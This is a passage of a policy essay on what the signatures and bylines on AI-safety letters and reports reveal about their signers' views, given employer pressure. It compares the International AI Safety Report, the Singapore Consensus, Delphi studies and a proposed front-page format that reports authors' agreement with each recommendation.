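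An employee's signature on a letter shows only what she thinks, whereas the two companies' endorsements are positions that their lobbyists and executives will have to defend or abandon. OpenAI also used its own words, saying that the world would need to slow AI's advance "at some point in the future" if progress became fast enough, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes Anthropic as saying that its research on self-improving AI showed the need for such tools.

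Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out. An official who took Zhao's signature as a sign of Meta's position would have been badly wrong, but she could reasonably conclude that Meta lets its senior scientists disagree with Zuckerberg in public, at least about something this mild.

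The letter was deliberately mild. thezvi praises it for saying about as much as it could without losing important signatories, and thinks the organisers were right to leave the phrase "emerging risks" vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, replied that readers would take the phrase to mean today's security problems, while many signatories meant something far worse. Employers' reviewers would presumably also have preferred the vaguer phrase, but neither thezvi nor Soares says that a company asked for it.

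Some signatories used the comments to make points that weren't in the text. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI could do more harm than good if done carelessly, and Stephanie Chan, also of Google, mentioned competition law as an obstacle. Swante Scholz, another Google employee, was willing to risk something close to disparagement. He wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely.

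### What a personal-capacity note changes

The organisers state on the website that all comments are "made in a personal capacity" and don't necessarily represent any company's views. Stan reported the same of the intelligence-explosion paper's authors. The company can point to such a note if a journalist treats a signature as company policy. The note may also make approval easier to get, because communications staff have less to worry about.

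But an author who writes in a personal capacity still owns her shares and still knows what she learned at work, and her confidentiality agreement still prevents her from telling readers about it. Even though Jakub Pachocki was speaking for himself in the intelligence-explosion paper, he couldn't have published OpenAI's internal data in it.

Authors can also choose which employer to mention, and there is nothing improper about a professor signing as one. Dawn Song signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July with her Meta title, then left Meta off the intelligence-explosion paper two months later. The July list also includes a Ben Bariach of Microsoft, who is probably the Bariach with a university affiliation on the later paper.

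The distinction between personal and company views barely works for the most senior people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and followed it on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, describes as a response to a sense of crisis. Nobody can say where his personal views stop and the company's begin. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the July letter by saying that the companies belonged to people like Amodei and that they "could just stop".

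### Whether the employer would object

Readers can judge how much they learn from a laboratory employee's signature by asking whether her employer opposes anything in the text. Suppose an official thinks a researcher is equally likely to agree or disagree with a proposal. The first two columns of figures are invented, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Employer's position | Signs if she agrees | Signs if she disagrees | Chance that a signatory agrees | Chance that a non-signatory agrees |
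|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the proposal | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| Opposes the proposal | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

When the employer supports a proposal, some employees who don't share the view will sign out of loyalty or because their manager did, so a signature is only modest evidence that the signer agrees. A signature against the employer's wishes is much stronger evidence, but most people who agree will then keep quiet, so a missing name is almost no evidence of what that person thinks.

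Employees sometimes sign statements that their employers disagree with. In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, a safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. A current OpenAI employee's signature in support of the bill belongs in the bottom row of the table, while one on *Pacing the Frontier* belongs in the top row because OpenAI also endorsed that letter.

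The intelligence-explosion paper is harder to classify because it makes so many recommendations. The table compares the main ones, taken from Chan and colleagues' summary on GovAI's website, with what OpenAI and Anthropic had said publicly by the time the paper came out.

| Recommendation | What the companies had said or done |
|---|---|
| Auditors inside the companies | Both had promised to admit outside evaluators |
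| Compulsory reports on how far AI does the research | Both had published some figures by choice |
| Compulsory reports on how companies divide their research spending | Chan and colleagues still lacked this data |
| International agreements to slow progress if necessary, and ways to verify them | Both had endorsed work on tools for this in July |
| Power to monitor risky experiments and shut them down | Amodei had suggested an agency that could halt a dangerous release, which comes later than an experiment |
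| A speed limit on capabilities growth | Neither endorsement in July went this far |
| AI research only in secure, isolated environments | Neither endorsement mentioned it |

When Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark asked for auditors, their employers had already accepted the idea, at least in principle. The companies' promises were voluntary and allowed exceptions. In October Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access" but did not include its models' architecture in the list of things employees should share, because it thought the risk of leaks was too high. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to Hindustan Times. A government that sent in auditors by law might not accept those terms, so compulsory supervision would require more from both companies than they had offered.

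The speed limit and the isolation requirement go further than anything in the table that the companies had accepted. Isolation would be especially awkward because cutting research systems off from outside networks slows the people who use them. Pachocki and Clark gave officials more information by signing a paper that includes these ideas than by signing the July letter. They gave less than the employees who backed SB 1047, because they were only asking policymakers to consider such measures and neither company had publicly opposed them.

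The most sought-after scientists may help set their company's position, whereas this way of reading signatures assumes that the company sets it and they then decide whether to defy it. According to an Axios report relayed by 72news.ru, people with machine-learning skills are so scarce and highly paid that AI companies need their leading researchers' approval for any deal with the Trump administration or with each other. The report also says researchers helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with legislators in several states. If so, OpenAI may have endorsed the July letter partly because people like Pachocki wanted it to, and his agreement with his employer doesn't make his signature any less sincere.

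Few of the other 329 OpenAI employees on the list have that kind of influence. In the same report, Axios treated the three October dismissals as a sign of how much dissent the company will tolerate.

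## Ways to separate writing a paper from endorsing it

Readers argue about what a long byline means partly because drafters put everyone on one list, regardless of what each person did or believes. Some groups have instead used separate lists or printed their disagreements beside the text.

### A few authors and many signatories

"Scientists rise up against statistical significance", a 2019 *Nature* comment, has three authors, Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane, and more than 800 signatories. The authors wrote a draft and invited other researchers to sign if they agreed with its message. About 250 did so within a day, and more than 800 within a week. The authors checked that signatories had worked in fields that rely on statistics, and published the names in a supplement.

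Readers of that comment can tell that three people wrote it and are responsible for it, and that the 800 signatories agree with it. The signatories got no credit for authorship and had to accept the text more or less as it was. This matters little for a short comment with one demand, but it would matter more for *Frontier AI Auditing*, where someone who accepts seven of the eight recommendations would have to endorse all eight or not sign. A list of signatories also leaves out everyone who read the draft and disagreed, as did the short list of "expert endorsers" on the chain-of-thought paper.

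### Workshop reports

People attend workshops to debate, so the organisers have to decide afterwards whose names belong on the write-up. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner and colleagues, came out of a day and a half of closed-door discussion that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted in July 2025. Six of its fourteen authors are starred as organisers and drafters. Six more participants, including Sayash Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, appear only in the acknowledgements, as people who contributed greatly to the discussion but "were unable to participate in the writing process".

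Toner and colleagues describe the participants' disagreements in their text. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards automated AI research or slower progress that levels off much earlier. Because the authors don't name who held each view, an employee of a frontier laboratory could describe using internal tools to build about a thousand practice environments for future models. But they also don't say how many held each view, so the participants may have split evenly or nineteen to one. They report "broad consensus" that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for, but readers can't tell whether Kapoor, who has argued that AI will change society slowly, shared this view.

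Other organisers have let participants choose whether to be named. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online workshop for computing teachers, unrelated to AI safety. Sixty-four people took part besides the nine organisers. The organisers decided to collect names only after circulating a draft, and eighteen participants asked to appear. The paper does not attribute ideas to individual participants, but the sections on the discussion rooms name their facilitators, so readers know whom to ask. Letting people choose after a draft has circulated protects them from seeming to support a text they never read, but readers cannot tell whether the other forty-six disagreed, forgot, or missed an email.

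### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 wanted one scientific account of AI risk from experts who disagree about it. The procedure is in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024):

1. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, appoints the writers and senior advisers and decides the scope.
2. An advisory panel, whose members governments nominate, comments on drafts.
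3. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to agreement. If they can't, the chair decides what the text will contain.
4. Panel members see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

The rules give only panel members the right to record a dissent. The writers, whom readers are more likely to think of as the authors, receive "shared credit" but no equivalent right. Perhaps the British officials who set up the process were more worried that a country would withdraw than that a writer would.

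One of the thirty-two panel members used the appendix of the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) to record objections. Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland thought the tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. In a second note he called the neglect of human rights assessments a significant omission. He later described himself in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) as a conduit to Ireland's AI experts, so his notes may contain several people's objections. The next two editions list no such appendix in their contents. Members may have settled their differences, put them in footnotes, or decided that a note wasn't worth writing.

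The disclaimer in the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gives the chair "ultimate responsibility" for a text that does not represent his views, or those of any writer, adviser or government. A year later the wording became "does not necessarily represent". Nobody, including the chair, has to agree with the report he is responsible for. This is reasonable for a survey of evidence that recommends no policies, because its readers mainly need a fair summary. It would be absurd for a position paper, because its readers would be getting recommendations that nobody publicly endorses.

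*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition, separates the roles most clearly. It lists two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a further writing group of twenty-four. Separate lists cover the twenty-four senior advisers and the panel, which gave "technical feedback only". Another list names eighteen companies that reviewed a draft, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bengio had kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest. The 2026 report does not show what the companies asked the writers to change.

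The lists don't match writers to sections either. Kapoor is listed only as a member of the 2025 writing group, but his university publicised his leading role in a section on open models (Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*). He told Ali that the contributors held "wildly different opinions" and that even setting out where they disagree is helpful.

The Bletchley summit determined which governments the organisers would ask for nominees, so anyone can see which are missing from the panel. Thirty countries had nominees in 2025 and twenty-nine in 2026, when the United States had none. Readers of an ordinary policy paper cannot compare its byline with a list of who was invited.

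People can easily blur these distinctions when they describe or promote a report. A post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, describes the 2026 edition as "authored by over 100 AI experts". The Social Science Research Council's catalogue entry for the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists Seoighe and other panel members together with the writers as authors. On Bengio's own website, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write that over a hundred experts contributed and "collectively had full discretion" over the content, whereas the report gives that discretion only to the writing team. Panel members also undertake to "share and promote the findings" at home, according to the UK government's web page about the panel. People who hear an official promote a report will probably assume that he agrees with it.

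For a United Nations panel on AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggests that members of an advisory council could add dissenting notes but would need a two-thirds majority for each change to the wording. That would stop one objector from diluting the text. Among twenty-two people whose limits on what they will sign are spread evenly from 0 to 10, as in the earlier example, a two-thirds rule would raise the average strength of the text from about 0.4 to about 3.5. But the council exists partly to secure political support, so its members could outvote the scientists on a scientific sentence.

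### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research problems that scientists from rival companies and countries agree are important. The first edition followed a conference in April 2025 and grouped the problems under assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), followed a conference in May 2026 and added society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents.

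For the second edition, Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev were lead writers, with four other writing coordinators. They started from the 2025 text, the International AI Safety Report and other lists of priorities, and sent a draft to a fourteen-member steering committee and all the conference participants. After several rounds of comments, they had a text meant to capture "points of broad consensus". It lists more than a hundred contributors from thirteen countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, a wider range of companies than on the chain-of-thought paper.

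A note says that contributors' views are their own and not necessarily their employers'. Casper and Mindermann don't report a vote, so readers can't tell whether a contributor from Huawei supports all the priorities or commented on one of them, or which priorities the writers dropped because someone objected. The subject was also easy to agree on, because policy research was outside the scope and few researchers oppose more money for research.

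The executive summary and the introduction both cite a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall and others as if it came out in 2005, although Bucknall is one of the contributors. This typing error is weak evidence of how closely contributors read the text, but it is what one would expect if a hundred people each read the parts they cared about.

An official who reads both the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report should not treat them as two independent opinions. Bengio chairs the report and helps steer the Consensus, Casper and Mindermann worked on both, and the Consensus uses the report as a source.

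### What Solomon saw in medical consensus conferences

From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held meetings like the ones in Singapore to address disputed medical questions. A panel with no known stake in the answer listened to experts for about two days, drafted a statement overnight, and presented it the next morning.

In *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015), the philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that these conferences usually came too late to settle anything, because researchers had already agreed. In 1994, for example, an NIH panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, about a decade after Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had linked it to ulcers. In Solomon's view, the conferences mainly supplied authority. The neutral panel and the public session made the conclusion look objective, which helped persuade doctors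 who hadn't followed the research.

She also distrusts group discussion as a way of finding the truth, because people defer to confident colleagues and keep their doubts to themselves. In earlier work she argued that science often does better when researchers keep disagreeing, provided each theory has some evidence that its rivals can't explain.

If Solomon is right, the Singapore participants probably learned little about which problems matter, though governments may have learned something from them. A conference on whether an intelligence explosion is likely would work less well, because the participants disagree and could reach a joint statement only by making it vague. The comparison with the NIH isn't exact, since the NIH kept committed researchers off its panels and the AI groups consist largely of them. But that difference makes her worry about confident colleagues more serious.

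### Rating one statement at a time

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get group judgements without meetings. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers or reasoning, and answer again. In an early study, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cripple American arms production. Over five rounds, the range of estimates narrowed from 50–5,000 to 167–360.

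Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the others. But a narrower range of answers doesn't show that anyone got closer to the truth. Participants with unusual opinions may move towards the middle to avoid justifying themselves again, or stop replying. Readers therefore need the answers from the first round as well as the last, and the number of people who dropped out.

They also need to know what the organisers mean by consensus. Ivan Diamond and colleagues reviewed a hundred Delphi studies in 2014. Among those that defined consensus as a percentage in agreement, the median threshold was 75%. At that threshold, a study could report consensus on a statement that up to a quarter of its participants rejected.

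A Delphi study can still produce a joint paper. One published in *Nature* in 2022 made recommendations for ending COVID-19 as a public health threat, based on a panel of 386 experts from 112 countries and territories. Jeffrey Lazarus and colleagues graded the panel's support for each of the 41 statements and 57 recommendations, with an A meaning that 90% to 99% agreed. The panel was eight times as large as the author list of *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the size of a group doesn't justify leaving such grades out.

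A single survey takes less work, and AI researchers have used one for this purpose. In May 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues at GovAI published *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They had sent a survey to ninety-two experts at AI companies, universities and nonprofits, and fifty-one (55%) replied. Participants rated fifty statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. On average they agreed with every statement, and 98% agreed at least somewhat with several practices, including risk assessments before release and audits by outsiders.

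Those figures are now dated, and the researchers chose whom to ask. Some of the statements were also hard to oppose, since hardly anyone thinks a company should skip risk assessments. But readers could see how much support each proposal had, which they can't learn from a byline. Markus Anderljung and Noemi Dreksler were among the survey's authors. Two months later Anderljung was first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Dreksler is second author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Both knew how to measure agreement with individual claims, but neither paper reports it for its own authors.

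The University of Chicago's business school regularly asks a panel of well-known economists whether they agree with a statement about policy, then publishes each person's name, answer, confidence level, and any comments. The members of its American panel are university professors, so few have employers who would object to their answers.

### A front page for thirty people

A hypothetical paper on how developers should report accidents involving their systems has thirty authors, eight of them from AI companies. Its front page follows the usual format, with all thirty names in one block and a note that authors don't necessarily endorse every claim. The group could replace this with the following, which uses invented names and numbers.

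Nine people remain in the byline. Abara answers for the whole text, and the others answer for the sections beside their names.

| Section | Wrote it | Changed its argument |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an accident | Abara, Brandt | Castillo |
| Accidents since 2023 | Brandt | Dufour, Eze |
| Lessons from aviation | Fujita | nobody |
| What a reporting agency could do | Abara, Greco | Haddad, Ivanova |

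The other twenty-one people comment on the draft, and the front page lists them as respondents. All thirty then rate the recommendations in a private online form. The paper prints the totals and the names of those who agree to publish their answers.

| Recommendation | Back it | Reject it | No view | Employer forbids an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies report serious accidents within 72 hours | 26 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
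| 2. The agency publishes every report within a year | 19 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3. The agency can suspend a model after an accident | 14 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

A third table covers the employers that reviewed the text.

| Employer | People | What it asked for | Where staff could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1 | nothing | all three |
| Company B | 2 | removal of the last section, which the authors refused | none |
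| Company C | 2 | removal of one confidential figure | recommendation 1 |
| Company D | 3 | "should" instead of "must" in recommendation 2 | recommendations 1 and 2 |

A short paragraph reports how people responded to the invitations. The drafters invited fifty-two people. Thirty joined, nine declined because they reject recommendation 3, six had no time, three couldn't get their employer's permission, and four never replied. Two of the nine who reject the recommendation explain their objections in an appendix.

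Finally, the front page links to a list of each person's jobs, shareholdings and funding. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* reports that the European Medicines Agency keeps its members' disclosure forms in a public database, while a committee of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews such forms in confidence. A paper that asks governments to regulate an industry should probably make this information public, as the medicines agency does.

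An official reading the old front page might have assumed that thirty experts want an agency with the power to suspend models. She learns from the new one that fourteen do, though the true figure could be as high as twenty-one if everyone whose employer forbade an answer agrees. But fifteen people reject the recommendation, counting the nine who declined and the six who voted no, which is one more than openly support it. The official still doesn't know what the field thinks, because the drafters chose the fifty-two, but she knows not to treat the recommendation as settled. She can also see that the first recommendation has far more support.

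### Objections to publishing more

Losing a place in the byline is a bigger deterrent to taking part than the time the form takes, especially for young researchers. Answering three questions takes a few minutes, which is unlikely to put off even busy people who have read the paper. Some of the twenty-one would probably have offered better comments if they had expected to become authors. Drafters could keep some of that help by promising a place in the byline to anyone whose comments change a section's argument.

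Employers' restrictions are a harder problem. A company may allow an employee to be listed among thirty authors, under a note that commits her to nothing, but still forbid her to vote for giving a regulator power over its products. Anonymous totals protect her only if each group is large enough to conceal individual votes. In the invented paper, only one person from an AI company can answer on recommendation 3, so splitting the totals by type of employer would reveal her vote. A company that lets its staff answer some questions but not others, as Company D does, also reveals which ones it considers sensitive. Its lawyers may notice this and forbid all answers. The front page would then contain less information than its designers hoped, but readers would still know why answers were missing.

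Opponents could also exploit printed disagreement. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product", and a company that wants to avoid regulation could similarly quote the six who reject recommendation 3 and leave out the fourteen who back it. Journalists notice disagreement too, and Computer Weekly headlined its article on the interim edition of Bengio's report *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. The headline was fair, but the report's writers might have preferred one about the risks.

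A 2016 experiment by the psychologist Derek Koehler suggests that layout matters. He showed people how many economists on the Chicago panel had agreed or disagreed with various statements. Participants who also read one comment from each side found it harder to tell issues on which the economists nearly all agreed from issues on which they were divided, even though they had seen the same counts as the others. A group that prints dissenting notes should therefore avoid giving one objector as much space as twenty-six supporters. For recommendation 1, it should print the count on the front page and the single objection in the appendix.
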